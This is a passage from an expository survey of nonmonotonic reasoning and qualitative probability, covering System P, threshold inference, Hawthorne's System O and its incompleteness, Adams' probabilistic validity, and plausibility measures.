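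Marushak mentions conditional probabilities as another way to rank possible events with probability 0 above contradictions, but they don't easily solve the problem either. Pruss (2024) considers a random number between 0 and 1, with comparisons defined straightforwardly from conditional probabilities. Under such a definition, the range from 1/4 to 1/2 is equally likely with and without its endpoint 1/2. But hitting 1/2 exactly is more likely than the impossible event, so additivity implies that the range is strictly more likely with the endpoint than without it. Pruss suggests weakening additivity.

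### When the language says more

Even for finitely many states, the agreement between orderings and sets of measures depends on how little the language can express. Suppose we add "it is possible that φ", true when φ holds in at least one of the states that the ordering ranks. Under one-to-one lifting, the impossible event is never at least as likely as a possible one, because it contains no states to match with those of the possible event. A measure, however, can give a possible event probability 0, so "if φ is possible, then φ is more likely than a contradiction" is valid for the orderings but not for sets of measures. Ding shows that the two logics coincide again if we admit only measures that give every possible event a probability above 0, a condition known as regularity.

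"More likely than" also separates them. Suppose one bettor's set contains a single measure, which gives b probability 2/3 and c probability 1/3. Another bettor's set contains this measure and a second that gives each horse 1/2. Both bettors accept b ≿ c and reject c ≿ b, so the original language does not distinguish them, and neither does an ordering that ranks b above c. But only the first bettor's measures all make b strictly more probable. Ding and colleagues therefore add a symbol for this stronger "more likely", with a cancellation axiom that makes the conclusion strict if at least one premise is strict. They prove the combined system complete for sets of measures.

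They then add an operator for what holds on at least one measure in the set, followed by operators for learning that a sentence is true and for becoming aware of a new one. Becoming aware of a new sentence splits every state in two, one where it is true and one where it is false. With this last operator, the language can express any comparison between whole-number multiples of probabilities, such as "a is at least twice as likely as b", even though it still contains no numerals.

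## Rules for "if a, then normally x"

Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw the conclusion but still think that birds normally fly. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor worked out which rules such reasoning obeys when it is interpreted using plausibility orderings. They read a |~ x as a willingness to jump to the conclusion x if a is true.

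Under an ordering, a |~ x holds if x is true in all the most plausible a-states, those for which no other a-state is strictly more plausible. Under threshold inference, it holds if the probability of x given a, μ(a and x) / μ(a), is at least t. If the ordering contains no a-states, or if a has probability 0, a |~ x holds automatically.

Both readings distinguish "if a, then normally x" from "normally, if a then x", where "if a then x" means only "not a, or x". Kraus and colleagues use penguins to show the difference. If one bird in a hundred is a penguin and no penguin flies, then "it is not a penguin, or it flies" is true of 99 birds in a hundred, but only because penguins are rare, and the probability that a penguin flies is 0.

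### From comparisons to conditionals

The language of ≿ already contains a default conditional, the comparison (a and x) ≻ (a and not-x). When finitely many states are all ranked by plausibility, best-case lifting makes this comparison true exactly when some state with a and x ranks above every state with a and not-x, which means that x holds in all the most plausible a-states. Under a probability measure, the comparison is true exactly when x has more than half of a's probability. This is majority inference. In the three-horse race, horse a normally wins under best-case lifting but not under majority inference.

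If the ordering leaves some states unranked against each other, linking default rules to "more likely than" requires the alternative definition, by which A is more likely than B when every B-state has a strictly more plausible A-state. Suppose there are three states, u, v and w, where u and v are equally plausible, w is unranked against both, and x is true only in u and w. By the standard definition, x is more likely than not-x, because u is as plausible as v but v is not as plausible as w. But x is not a default conclusion, because it is false in v, which is one of the most plausible states. The alternative definition agrees that x is not more likely than not-x, because no x-state is strictly more plausible than v.

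For a threshold of 0.9, the event "a and x" must be at least nine times as likely as "a and not x", a condition that the language of ≿ cannot directly express.

### System P

Kraus and colleagues call their central system P, for "preferential". One can present it with six rules:

- Reflexivity: a |~ a.
- Left equivalence: if a |~ x, and a and b are logically equivalent, then b |~ x.
- Right weakening: if a |~ x, and x entails y, then a |~ y.
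- AND: if a |~ x and a |~ y, then a |~ (x and y).
- OR: if a |~ x and b |~ x, then (a or b) |~ x.
- Cautious monotony: if a |~ x and a |~ y, then (a and x) |~ y.

These rules also yield cut: if a |~ x and (a and x) |~ y, then a |~ y.

The paper supports the less obvious rules with everyday examples. For cut, if we expect rain tonight, and the racehorse Fireball should normally win tomorrow if it rains, then we expect Fireball to win. For cautious monotony, if we expect both rain and a win for Fireball, then we should still expect Fireball to win after it has rained. For OR, suppose the evening will normally be great if John comes to the party, and also if Cathy comes. Someone who hears that at least one of them is coming should then expect a great evening.

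The first three rules hold under any plausibility ordering. AND holds because if x and y are each true in every most plausible a-state, so is their conjunction. For OR, take a most plausible state among those where a or b is true. If a is true there, no a-state is more plausible, so x holds by the first premise. If b is true there, x holds by the second. For cautious monotony, take a most plausible state s among those where a and x are true. If some a-state were more plausible than s, then some most plausible a-state would also be more plausible than s. But x is true in every most plausible a-state, so this contradicts the choice of s. Hence s is a most plausible a-state, and y holds there.

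The last argument assumes that every a-state is either a most plausible a-state or less plausible than one that is. This always holds when there are finitely many states. It can fail when there are infinitely many, as in Lewis's example of the worlds where he is over seven feet tall, so Kraus and colleagues require it and call it smoothness.

They also prove the converse, that every relation obeying the rules of P comes from some ordering. The proof has to allow different states to make exactly the same sentences true, just as the earlier race example needed two states in which c wins, one dry and one wet.

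System P leaves out monotony, the rule that if a |~ x then (a and b) |~ x, because birds normally fly but birds that are penguins don't. It also has to leave out contraposition, the step from a |~ x to not-x |~ not-a, because contraposition would let us derive monotony. We could turn a |~ x into not-x |~ not-a, weaken the conclusion to "not a, or not b", and contrapose again to get (a and b) |~ x.

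### The same rules at a threshold of 0.9

Threshold inference satisfies reflexivity, left equivalence and right weakening, because a sentence is certain given itself, equivalent sentences have the same probability, and a sentence is at least as probable as anything that entails it. It does not satisfy the other rules.

Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes. In one the night stays dry and Fireball wins, in another it rains and Fireball loses, and in the other eight it rains and Fireball wins. "It rains" and "Fireball wins" each have probability 0.9, but their conjunction has probability 0.8, so AND fails. If it rains, Fireball wins in eight of the nine remaining outcomes. The probability of a win drops from 0.9 to 8/9, just under the threshold, so cautious monotony fails as well. Someone who reasons by this threshold would expect rain and also expect a win, but would stop expecting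 the win once it rained.

For cut, suppose that rain has probability 0.9, and that Fireball wins with probability 0.9 if it rains and certainly loses if it stays dry. Then Fireball wins with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The party example is a counterexample to OR. Suppose there are eleven equally likely outcomes in which at least one guest comes. In nine, John and Cathy both come and the evening is great. In one, only John comes, and in another, only Cathy comes, and the evening is dull both times. Given that John comes, the evening is great in nine cases out of ten, and the same is true of Cathy. Given that at least one of them comes, it is great in only nine cases out of eleven, or about 0.82. The probability is lower because the two premises share the same nine great evenings but each has a different dull one, and the conclusion covers both dull evenings.

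The next table lists the lowest probability each conclusion can have if every premise has a probability of at least 0.9. The examples above reach these values, so none of the bounds could be higher.

| Rule | Lowest probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Cautious monotony | 8/9, about 0.89 |
| OR | 9/11, about 0.82 |
| Cut | 0.81 |
| AND | 0.8 |
| Monotony | 0 |

Makinson (2012) emphasizes in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* that monotony differs from the other four rules. If the probability of x given a is below 1, however slightly, we can choose b so that x is impossible given a and b. With the other four rules, the conclusion's probability can fall only a little below t, and the possible drop shrinks as t rises, which makes probabilistic models of System P possible. At t = 1 all four rules hold, but so does monotony, and "normally" then means "certainly".

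AND fails in the three-horse race. "b does not win" and "c does not win" each have probability 0.7, but their conjunction, "a wins", has probability 0.4. The bridge translates the two premises of AND into ("a or c wins") ≻ ("b wins") and ("a or b wins") ≻ ("c wins"), and the conclusion into ("a wins") ≻ ("b or c wins"). This inference is an instance of Halpern's qualitative property, so AND is the counterpart, for conditionals, of the principle that separates best-case lifting from probability.

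Kraus and colleagues knew that a threshold invalidates cut and cautious monotony. They describe cut as saying that confidence does not decrease along a chain of inferences, and they grant that one may well be unwilling to accept it. They also consider a non-numerical objection to OR. Suppose a |~ x means "if a is all I know, I may suppose x", and I would not normally know whether a is true. Knowing a would then be abnormal, and so would knowing not-a, so either might justify supposing x. But learning "a or not a" would tell me nothing new, so it would not justify supposing x, as OR requires. They reply that this reading leaves the words "I know that" implicit in a. Once these words are written out, the example refutes only the step from "if I know a, then normally x" and "if I know b, then normally x" to "if I know that a or b, then normally x". They keep OR because that step, which nobody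 would defend, is not an instance of it.

Makinson, a logician, doubts the AND rule even when no numbers are involved. Someone who writes a long book may reasonably believe each statement in it and still believe that the book contains a mistake. On this view, the ordering makes "normally" too strong because it allows any number of conclusions to be combined, even though each may have exceptions. The objection seems right for long lists of conclusions but less serious for two or three.

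### System O

In 1996 the philosopher James Hawthorne proposed a system of rules that are sound for threshold inference at every threshold above 0. System O keeps reflexivity, left equivalence and right weakening, and weakens the other three rules:

- Very cautious monotony: if a |~ (x and y), then (a and x) |~ y.
- Exclusive OR: if a |~ x and b |~ x, and a and b exclude each other, then (a or b) |~ x.
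- Weak AND: if a |~ x and (a and not-y) |~ y, then a |~ (x and y).

Very cautious monotony is sound because going from a to "a and x" removes only states where x is false, so the share of states with both x and y cannot fall. Exclusive OR is sound because, when a and b cannot both be true, the probability of x given "a or b" is a weighted average of its probabilities given a and given b. If both are at least t, so is the average. The second premise of weak AND, "if a and not-y, then normally y", looks contradictory. The probability of y given "a and not-y" is 0 unless "a and not-y" itself has probability 0. The premise therefore amounts to y being certain given a, so adding y to the conclusion does not change the conclusion's probability.

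All of these rules follow from System P, so they hold for plausibility orderings as well. Putting AND back restores the rest of P, which is why Hawthorne and Makinson (2007), in *The quantitative/qualitative watershed for rules of uncertain inference*, speak of a watershed. The derivations are short:

- Cautious monotony. From a |~ x and a |~ y, AND gives a |~ (x and y), and very cautious monotony gives (a and x) |~ y.
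- Cut. Split a into the cases with x and the cases without it. In the first, y normally holds, and in the second, not-x certainly holds, so exclusive OR gives a |~ (not-x or y). AND combines this with a |~ x, and y follows.
- OR. Split "a or b" into the cases with b and the cases without it. In the first, x normally holds, and the second are all a-cases, so exclusive OR gives (a or b) |~ (x or a). Splitting by a instead gives (a or b) |~ (x or not-a). AND combines the two into (a or b) |~ x.

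Adding monotony to System O has an even stronger effect, as Makinson points out. Monotony takes us from a |~ y to (a and not-y) |~ y, which is the odd premise of weak AND. So O with monotony yields AND, O with AND is System P, and P with monotony is ordinary deductive logic.

System O is weak partly because its rules must hold even for very low thresholds. With t = 1/3 and three evenly matched horses, we would accept of each horse that it will win. The rules of O even hold if a |~ x means only that a does not rule x out. If the threshold is above one half, we can add the rule that if a |~ x and a |~ not-x, then a |~ ⊥, because two exclusive conclusions cannot both have more than half of the probability.

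### Negation rationality

Threshold inference also obeys a principle of another form, negation rationality:

If a |~ x, then (a and b) |~ x or (a and not-b) |~ x.

The probability of x given a is a weighted average of the probabilities of x given a-and-b and given a-and-not-b. If both were below the threshold t, the average would be too. So if Fireball will normally win, it will normally win on dry ground or it will normally win on wet ground.

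System O cannot prove that if we accept x given a, we must also accept x given a and b, or x given a and not-b. Makinson shows this with two probability measures, and his argument also works at a threshold of 0.9. Suppose two experts both think that dry and wet ground are equally likely. The first gives Fireball a probability of winning of 1 on dry ground and 0.8 on wet, and the second gives 0.8 on dry and 1 on wet. Both therefore give 0.9 overall. If we accept a conditional exactly when both experts' probabilities reach 0.9, we accept that Fireball will win, but not that Fireball will win if the ground is dry, nor that Fireball will win if it is wet.

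This joint relation still obeys every rule of System O. Each rule has a single conclusion, so if both experts accept the premises, both accept the conclusion. Negation rationality has two possible conclusions, and the experts can accept different ones.

Partial orderings violate the principle for a similar reason. Suppose winning on dry ground is more plausible than losing on wet ground, winning on wet ground is more plausible than losing on dry ground, and no other pair of these four states is ranked. The two wins are the most plausible states, so Fireball normally wins. But if the ground is dry, only a win and a loss remain, and neither is ranked above the other. The same is true if the ground is wet.

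If an ordering ranks every pair of states, negation rationality holds, and so do two stronger principles that fail for thresholds. One of them, rational monotony, lets us add b to the condition of a |~ x whenever we do not have a |~ not-b. It fails at a threshold of 0.9 if there are ten equally likely a-states, b is true in two of them, and x is false only in one of those two. Given a, x has probability 0.9 and not-b has probability 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the rule applies. But x has probability one half given a and b.

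Disjunctive rationality drops the requirement that the two cases exclude each other: if (a or b) |~ x, then a |~ x or b |~ x. The party example, with different weights, is a counterexample. Suppose John comes alone in 9 cases, Cathy comes alone in 9, and both come in 2, and the evening is great unless both come. It is then great in 18 of the 20 cases in which someone comes, but in only 9 of the 11 in which John comes, and the same is true of Cathy.

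### Is System O complete?

A Horn rule has any number of premises and one conclusion. Negation rationality is not a Horn rule, so it does not settle whether System O proves every Horn rule that holds for thresholds.

No system of finite-premise rules that are sound at every threshold can prove every valid inference from infinitely many premises. Suppose a |~ x₁, a |~ x₂ and so on without end, where the conclusions all exclude each other. At most 1/t of them can have probability t or more given a, so a must have probability 0, and a |~ ⊥ follows. A proof of this could use only finitely many of the premises, and no finite number of them is enough at every threshold, because n equally likely conclusions all qualify if t is 1/n.

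In 2007 Hawthorne and Makinson conjectured that O is complete for Horn rules with finitely many premises. System P proves every such rule that is sound for thresholds, so any counterexample would have to be provable in P but not in O. Hawthorne and Makinson had reason for optimism because the best-known rules of that kind had turned out to be unsound and their own attempts to find a counterexample had repeatedly failed. Paris and Simmonds refuted the conjecture in *O Is Not Enough* (2009).

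One of their simplest counterexamples concerns three cases a₁, a₂ and a₃ that exclude each other:

If (a₁ or a₂) |~ x, (a₁ or a₃) |~ x and (a₂ or a₃) |~ x, then (a₁ or a₂ or a₃) |~ x.

The proof that the rule is sound uses the surplus of a case c, defined as μ(c and x) − t × μ(c). The relation c |~ x holds exactly when c's surplus is not negative, and the surpluses of exclusive cases add up. By the three premises, each pair of surpluses sums to at least 0. Adding these three sums counts every surplus twice, so twice the total is at least 0, and therefore so is the total. System O cannot reproduce the last step, dividing by two. Ordinary finite cancellation without comparability also lacked a way to repeat a comparison and then divide.

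At the party, the three cases are John alone, Cathy alone and both together. The rule then shows that OR needs a third premise to hold for thresholds, that the evening is normally great if exactly one of them comes. This premise is false in the example with eleven outcomes, where the evening was dull whenever exactly one came.

Makinson gives an elementary proof that O does not yield the three-case rule. The proof uses three good states and three bad ones, with each good state paired with a bad one. An exception is a state where a is true and x is false. Let a |~ x hold if there are no exceptions, or if there are two good states where a and x are both true such that every exception is the bad partner of one of them.

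Exclusive OR is the only rule of O that isn't obvious. If both of its premises had exceptions, each would require two good states of its own, making four, but there are only three. So at least one premise has no exceptions, and the good states that cover the other premise's exceptions also cover the conclusion's.

Suppose each of the three cases consists of a good state and its partner, and x is true only in the good states. Any two cases together have two exceptions, which their two good states cover. All three together have three exceptions, which two good states cannot cover. So the premises of the three-case rule hold, but its conclusion fails.

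Adding this rule to O would not make it complete for threshold inference. Paris and Simmonds proved that no finite set of Horn rules is complete for it, and they specified an infinite set that is. System P needs only six rules for plausibility orderings. The same contrast appears in the language of ≿, where best-case lifting has a short list of axioms and probability has an infinite one.

### Larger families of cases

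A procedure generates their infinite set of rules one at a time, and the form of the rules is hard to predict. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* still calls the completeness problem for thresholds "notoriously involved". Hawthorne looked for a more transparent list in a chapter of Hansson (2014), *David Makinson on Classical Methods for Non-Classical Problems*. His system O+ extends O with a rule for each number n from 2 upwards: given n + 1 exclusive cases, if x normally holds in every combination of n of them, then x normally holds in all n + 1 together. The rule for n = 2 is the three-case rule.

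Hawthorne proves all of these rules from O with negation rationality. For three cases, the premise (a₁ or a₂) |~ x gives a₁ |~ x or a₂ |~ x by negation rationality. Exclusive OR then combines the first with (a₂ or a₃) |~ x, or the second with (a₁ or a₃) |~ x, and either way the result is (a₁ or a₂ or a₃) |~ x. Surprisingly, a principle with an "either ... or" conclusion leads to new rules with a single conclusion.

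Hawthorne left open whether O+ is complete for finite-premise Horn rules. It is not, because it misses a rule about four exclusive cases:

If (a₁ or a₂) |~ x, (a₁ or a₃) |~ x, (a₁ or a₄) |~ x and (a₂ or a₃ or a₄) |~ x, then (a₁ or a₂ or a₃ or a₄) |~ x.

The rule is sound, since adding the first three premises to twice the fourth counts every surplus three times. To show that O+ does not prove it, we can extend Makinson's construction to four good states and their four bad partners. Number the pairs 1 to 4, and call {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4} the groups. Let a |~ x hold in any of these situations:

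- There are no exceptions.
- For some group, a and x are true in all its good states, and every exception is a bad partner of one of them.
- a and x are true in all four good states, and the exceptions are at most three bad states.

Any two groups share a member, so two exclusive premises cannot both have exceptions, and exclusive OR holds as before. For Hawthorne's additional rules, suppose first that one of the n + 1 cases contains no exception. The premise that omits this case then covers all the exceptions, so the conclusion holds. Otherwise every case contains a bad state, so there are only three or four cases, and checking the possible arrangements shows that the conclusion holds whenever all the premises do. The relation therefore obeys O+, but it does not obey the new rule. If each case consists of a good state and its partner, and x is true only in the good states, all four premises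 of the new rule hold, but its conclusion has four exceptions and fails.

Negation rationality does prove the four-case rule. If a₁ |~ x holds, exclusive OR combines it with the fourth premise. If it fails, the first three premises give a₂ |~ x, a₃ |~ x and a₄ |~ x, and exclusive OR combines a₃ |~ x and a₄ |~ x with (a₁ or a₂) |~ x. The example therefore does not settle Hawthorne's other question, whether O with negation rationality proves every sound finite-premise rule.

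Makinson shows that this combined system is sound even without the full addition law for probabilities. Apart from some elementary conditions, it is enough that, when a and b are mutually exclusive, the probability of x given "a or b" lies between its probabilities given a and given b. He also describes axioms for conditional probability that keep this property and use no numerical operations.

### Arguments without a conditional

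AND can fail even without conditionals. In *Probabilistic consequence relations*, Égré and Ripley (2024) study arguments between ordinary sentences, with no symbol for "normally", and allow several conclusions as well as several premises. If validity means that at least one conclusion reaches a high probability threshold whenever every premise does, AND fails as it does for threshold inference. In a fair lottery with three tickets, "ticket 1 will lose" and "ticket 2 will lose" each have probability 2/3, but their conjunction has probability 1/3.

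Raising the threshold to 1 restores classical logic for arguments with one conclusion, but not for arguments with several alternative conclusions. "It will rain or it will not" is certain even when neither "it will rain" nor "it will not rain" is certain. The argument from the first sentence to the other two as alternative conclusions therefore does not preserve certainty.

Égré and Ripley also examine a more lenient standard, symmetric consequence, which requires only that if all the premises are highly probable, the conclusions are not all highly improbable. At a threshold of 0.9, the step from two premises to their conjunction meets this standard, since the conjunction has a probability of at least 0.8. With enough premises, however, the conjunction's probability can fall to 0, and the step fails here too. As the threshold approaches 1, symmetric consequence approaches classical logic,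 but preservation of high probability does not.

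## When probabilities obey the qualitative rules

At a fixed threshold below 1, threshold inference violates the AND rule because the conclusion can be slightly less probable than the premises. This drop in probability shrinks as the premises become more probable. In *The Logic of Conditionals* (1965), the philosopher Ernest Adams based a standard of validity on this fact. An inference is valid if we can bring the probability of its conclusion as close to 1 as we like by making its premises probable enough. By this standard, the valid rules are those of System P.

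### Conditionals as bets

Adams wanted to explain why truth tables mislead us about everyday conditionals. Suppose Smith will retire if Brown wins the election, and Brown will win if Smith dies before polling day. According to truth tables, it follows that if Smith dies before polling day, Smith will retire, but nobody would conclude this. Adams doubted that the word "true" has a clear sense for a conditional whose first part turns out false, so he asked when it is reasonable to bet on one. A bet on "if a, then x" wins if a and x are both true, loses if a is true and x is false, and is called off if a is false. It is a good bet if it is much more likely to win than to lose, which means x has a high probability given a.

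Adams defines an inference as valid if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whenever every premise has probability at least 1 − δ, the conclusion has probability at least 1 − ε. AND meets this standard. An exception to "x and y" is an exception to x or to y, so the conclusion's uncertainty (1 minus its probability) is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If both premises have probability 0.995, for example, the conclusion has probability at least 0.99. Monotony still fails, because its premise can be nearly certain while its conclusion has probability 0.

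Adams also found a test for any inference from finitely many premises. The inference is valid exactly when we can select some of the premises (perhaps all, perhaps none) so that two conditions hold:

- Whenever the bet on the conclusion loses, at least one selected bet loses.
- Whenever at least one selected bet wins and none loses, the bet on the conclusion wins.

The AND rule satisfies both conditions. If a is true and "x and y" is false, at least one premise loses. If one premise wins and the other does not lose, then a, x and y are all true, so the conclusion wins. Contraposition, the step from a |~ x to not-x |~ not-a, fails the second condition, because when a and x are both true, the premise wins but the bet on the conclusion is off.

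This is less damaging to ordinary reasoning than it may seem. Contraposition can lead from a probable premise to an improbable conclusion only when x is probable anyway. For example, a match may be likely to go ahead even if it rains, but it doesn't follow that if the match is off, it hasn't rained. Adams points out that English speakers say "even if" in such cases, so someone who hears a plain "if" can usually contrapose safely.

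### Adding up uncertainties

In every valid inference, including AND, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Makinson traces the idea to George Boole's work of 1854 and credits Adams with extending it to conditional probabilities. We can prove the bound from the betting test. Let L be the event that at least one selected bet loses, and W the event that at least one wins and none loses. Some selected bet is on exactly when L or W occurs. A selected premise with uncertainty u loses in a fraction u of the cases where its bet is on, and so in at most a fraction u of "L or W". L's share of "L or W" is therefore at most the sum of the uncertainties. The bet on the conclusion loses only in L and wins throughout W, so its uncertainty cannot exceed L's share. If L and W both have probability 0, the bet on the conclusion has no chance of losing.

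If two premises each have probability 0.9, the bound guarantees that the conclusion has probability at least 0.8, the value that AND reached in the example of rain and Fireball. With ten premises at 0.99, the guaranteed minimum is 0.9. The conclusion's probability can be this low if there are a hundred equally likely outcomes and each premise is false in a different one, which leaves 90 where all ten are true. With ten premises at 0.9, the bound is 0, so it guarantees nothing about the conclusion.

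A hundred premises with probability 0.99 each do not guarantee a probable conclusion. In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, but they cannot all lose. Makinson objects that the limit approach leaves us open to this paradox because it restores AND without reservation. The objection holds against anyone who takes validity in Adams's sense as permission to accept a conclusion whenever the premises seem probable enough. But Adams's definition guarantees a probable conclusion only if the premises' probabilities can be raised far enough, and here they cannot. Exactly one ticket wins, so the hundred probabilities of losing add up to 99 and cannot all exceed 0.99.

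### Why the valid rules are those of System P

OR and cautious monotony pass the betting test, as AND does, and the remaining rules of System P never make a conclusion less probable than its premise, so everything that System P proves is valid in Adams's sense. A short construction shows the converse, that System P proves everything valid in Adams's sense.

Suppose System P cannot derive b |~ y from a finite list of premises. By the completeness of System P, there is a finite plausibility ordering in which the premises hold and b |~ y fails. So y is false in some state s that is among the most plausible b-states. Arrange all the states in a line, with more plausible states ahead of less plausible ones and only the states more plausible than s ahead of s. Then s is the first b-state in the line. For each premise a |~ x, the first a-state in the line is one of the most plausible a-states, so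 x is true there.

Next we give the first state a probability close to 1, the second a tiny fraction of that, the third the same tiny fraction of the second, and so on. When we condition on any event, its first state has almost all of the probability. Every premise is therefore nearly certain, but y is almost certainly false given b.

So when System P cannot derive a conclusion, the conclusion's probability can be close to 0 even though the premises' probabilities are close to 1. This explains why, as Adams noted, two of his requirements are equivalent. He first required only that nobody should be justified in asserting the premises and denying the conclusion, and then adopted the apparently stronger condition that the conclusion must be probable.

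Adams gave eight rules that generate all valid inferences from finitely many premises, 25 years before Kraus and colleagues published System P. AND, OR and cut are among them. Cautious monotony is not, but it follows from another of the eight: if (a or b) |~ x and b |~ not-x, then a |~ x. Adams also found that adding the unrestricted chaining of conditionals used in the Smith example would restore all of classical logic, as adding monotony would.

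### Lossy rules

Makinson proposes still using AND when probabilities are not close to 1, and recording how much probability it may lose. He calls such a rule "lossy", by analogy with digital image compression, where each step may lose some detail but only a limited amount. The rules of System O lose no probability, because they are sound at every threshold. Adams's bound limits the loss from AND, but the loss from monotony has no such limit.

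To track the loss, we attach an error estimate to each line of a proof. A premise's estimate is its own uncertainty, and the estimate for a |~ a is 0. Each rule of System O gives its conclusion the largest estimate among its premises, while AND adds the estimates of its two premises. Suppose Fireball will start well with probability 0.95 and finish strongly with probability 0.97 if it rains, and will do both with probability 0.9 if it stays dry. AND gives an error of 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 for doing both in the rain. Exclusive OR then combines the rainy and dry cases and keeps the larger error, 0.1. So Fireball will do both with probability at least 0.9, whatever the chance of rain. Adams's bound, which adds all three uncertainties, guarantees only 0.82.

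The bookkeeping gives a looser bound than Adams's when a proof uses a premise twice. If x, y and z each have probability 0.99 and we join "x and y" to "y and z", the bookkeeping records an error of 0.04 because it counts y twice. Adams's bound counts each premise once and gives 0.03.

Both methods assume the worst case, in which no exception to x is also an exception to y. The exact loss is smaller than in that case by the probability that x and y are both false. If x and y each have probability 0.9 and have the same exceptions, their conjunction also has probability 0.9.

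Makinson also gives sharper limits for particular rules. For cut and OR, the conclusion is at least as probable as the product of the premises' probabilities. He asks whether there is a better formula for OR, and we can find one using odds. Every (a or b)-state without x is an a-state or a b-state without x, and the (a or b)-states with x include all the a-states and b-states with x. The odds against x given "a or b" are therefore at most the sum of the odds against x given a and given b. If both premises have probability 0.9, these odds are at most 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9, so the conclusion's probability is at least 9/11, the lowest value found earlier, whereas the product is only 0.81. *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* similarly follows probability bounds through each of the rules.

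Johnson and Parikh, whose work Makinson discusses, tried to defend a statistical form of monotony. If x is probable given a, it is nearly as probable given "a and b" for the great majority of events b. Makinson replies that one unlucky choice of b, or one made by an opponent in a debate, can still be disastrous.

### Big-stepped probabilities

Some probability measures obey System P without taking limits or keeping track of lost probability. In a big-stepped measure, each state is more probable than all the less probable states together, and no two states are equally probable. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 meet this condition, since 0.6 exceeds 0.3 + 0.1 and 0.3 exceeds 0.1, but 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 do not, because 0.5 only equals 0.3 + 0.2.

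These measures obey a strict union principle for events that share no states: if A ≻ B and A ≻ C, then A ≻ (B or C). Take the most probable state among all those in A, B and C. It cannot be in B, because it would then outweigh all of A and A ≻ B would be false. It cannot be in C for the same reason. So it is in A, and it outweighs B and C together.

The restriction to events that share no states is essential. Suppose states a, b and c have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then "a or c", at 0.7, is more probable than a and more probable than b, but less probable than "a or b", at 0.9. Quasi-additivity also holds, because these are ordinary probabilities.

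In a big-stepped measure, the most probable state where a is true has more than half of a's probability, so x follows from a by majority inference exactly when x is true in that state. Majority inference therefore gives the same results as a plausibility ordering that ranks all the states without ties, and it obeys every rule of System P. *Possibilistic and Standard Probabilistic Semantics of Conditional Knowledge Bases* (Benferhat, Dubois and Prade, 1999) uses these measures, which Snow had studied earlier, to interpret System P without the infinitely small probabilities of some earlier accounts.

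Doder (2011), in *A Logic with Big-Stepped Probabilities That Can Model Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, gives a complete proof system for a language with these measures and numerical probabilities. Two of its axioms set these measures apart by requiring that no two states be equally likely, and that a state likelier than each of several others be likelier than all of them together. The system also needs rules with infinitely many premises. The statement "the probability of a is above 0" contradicts the infinite list "the probability of a is at most 1/n", for every positive integer n, but no finite proof can show this because the statement is consistent with any finite part of the list.

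Few real situations have such lopsided probabilities. A race between three evenly matched horses does not, and with twenty states the least likely must have a probability below one in 500,000. The property also depends on how finely we describe the states. If we add the result of a fair coin toss to each state, a state with probability 0.6 splits into two with probability 0.3 each, and the measure is no longer big-stepped, although nobody's opinion about the race has changed. Big-stepped measures are therefore more useful as models for studying the rules than as descriptions of what someone believes.

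### The condition behind the agreement

By the 1990s, researchers had found that several interpretations of "if a, then normally x", written a |~ x, obey exactly the rules of System P. These include plausibility orderings, possibility measures, limiting probabilities and ordinal rankings. With limiting probabilities, a |~ x holds if the probability of x given a tends to 1 along a sequence of measures. Ordinal rankings give each state a degree of surprise, with 0 for unsurprising states and higher whole numbers for more surprising ones. An event is as surprising as its least surprising state.

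Friedman and Halpern explain the coincidence in *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*. The only general requirement on their plausibility measures, whose values need not be numbers, is that no event is less plausible than any part of it. They let a |~ x hold if "a and x" is more plausible than "a and not-x", or if a is as implausible as the impossible event. The first three rules of System P then hold automatically. AND, OR and cautious monotony hold exactly when the measure meets two further conditions:

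- If A, B and C share no states, (A or B) ≻ C and (A or C) ≻ B, then A ≻ (B or C).
- If A and B are null, so is "A or B".

The first condition is Halpern's qualitative property, restricted to events that do not overlap. To derive AND from it, we divide the a-states into those where x and y are both true (A), only x is true (B), and x is false (C). The premise a |~ x gives (A or B) ≻ C. The premise a |~ y gives (A or C) ≻ B, because "A or C" contains every a-state with y and B contains only states without it. The condition then yields A ≻ (B or C), which is the conclusion of AND. Since A is also more plausible than B alone, cautious monotony follows. The second condition handles OR when both premises hold only because a and b are null.

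All of the interpretations meet the first condition. Possibility measures, rankings and plausibility orderings compare events by their best states, and the earlier argument for Halpern's property shows that the best states of the three events must be in A. With limiting probabilities, the premises mean that B's and C's shares of the three events both tend to 0, so their sum also tends to 0 and A's share tends to 1. The condition fails with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 because the shares being added don't tend to 0.

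Completeness requires only a weak condition, which Friedman and Halpern call richness. A class of models is rich if, for any finite list of mutually exclusive sentences, some model in the class ranks them in strictly descending order, with the last one null. Friedman and Halpern prove that a class meeting the two conditions has no rules beyond those of System P exactly when it is rich. Such models are enough because, for any inference that System P does not prove, the single-file construction gives a model of this kind that refutes it.

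This result limits what we can infer. From "Fireball normally wins" we would like to infer that Fireball normally wins if a coin in the crowd lands heads. System P does not allow this, because in some models heads is the exceptional case in which Fireball loses. Adding more models of the same kind can't help. Friedman and Halpern suggest restricting the models instead, for example to those in which the coin is irrelevant to the race, but the class of models is then no longer rich. Most researchers have preferred to choose one model that best fits the given conditionals and accept whatever holds in it.

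### Rational monotony

Rational monotony lets us go from a |~ x to (a and b) |~ x unless a |~ not-b. When finitely many states are all ranked, the most plausible a-states form a single level. If a |~ not-b fails, b is true in some of them. The most plausible states where a and b are both true are then among them, so x is true there too.

This argument fails if some states can't be ranked against each other. Suppose that horse a is a more plausible winner than c, but b has never raced on this course, and nobody can rank it against either. The most plausible states are those where a or b wins, so c normally loses, but we can't rule out that a loses too. If we then learn that a has lost, only b and c remain, and since they are unranked, we can no longer conclude that c loses. Under rational monotony, we would have to keep that conclusion. Dropping it seems right, because we expected c to lose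 only because a was the more plausible winner.

The same thing can happen with limiting probabilities, if the measures alternate between two opinions about b. Here n is the position of a measure in the sequence:

| Winner | Probability when n is odd | Probability when n is even |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/n | nearly 1 |
| b | nearly 1 | 1/n² |
| c | 1/n² | 1/n |

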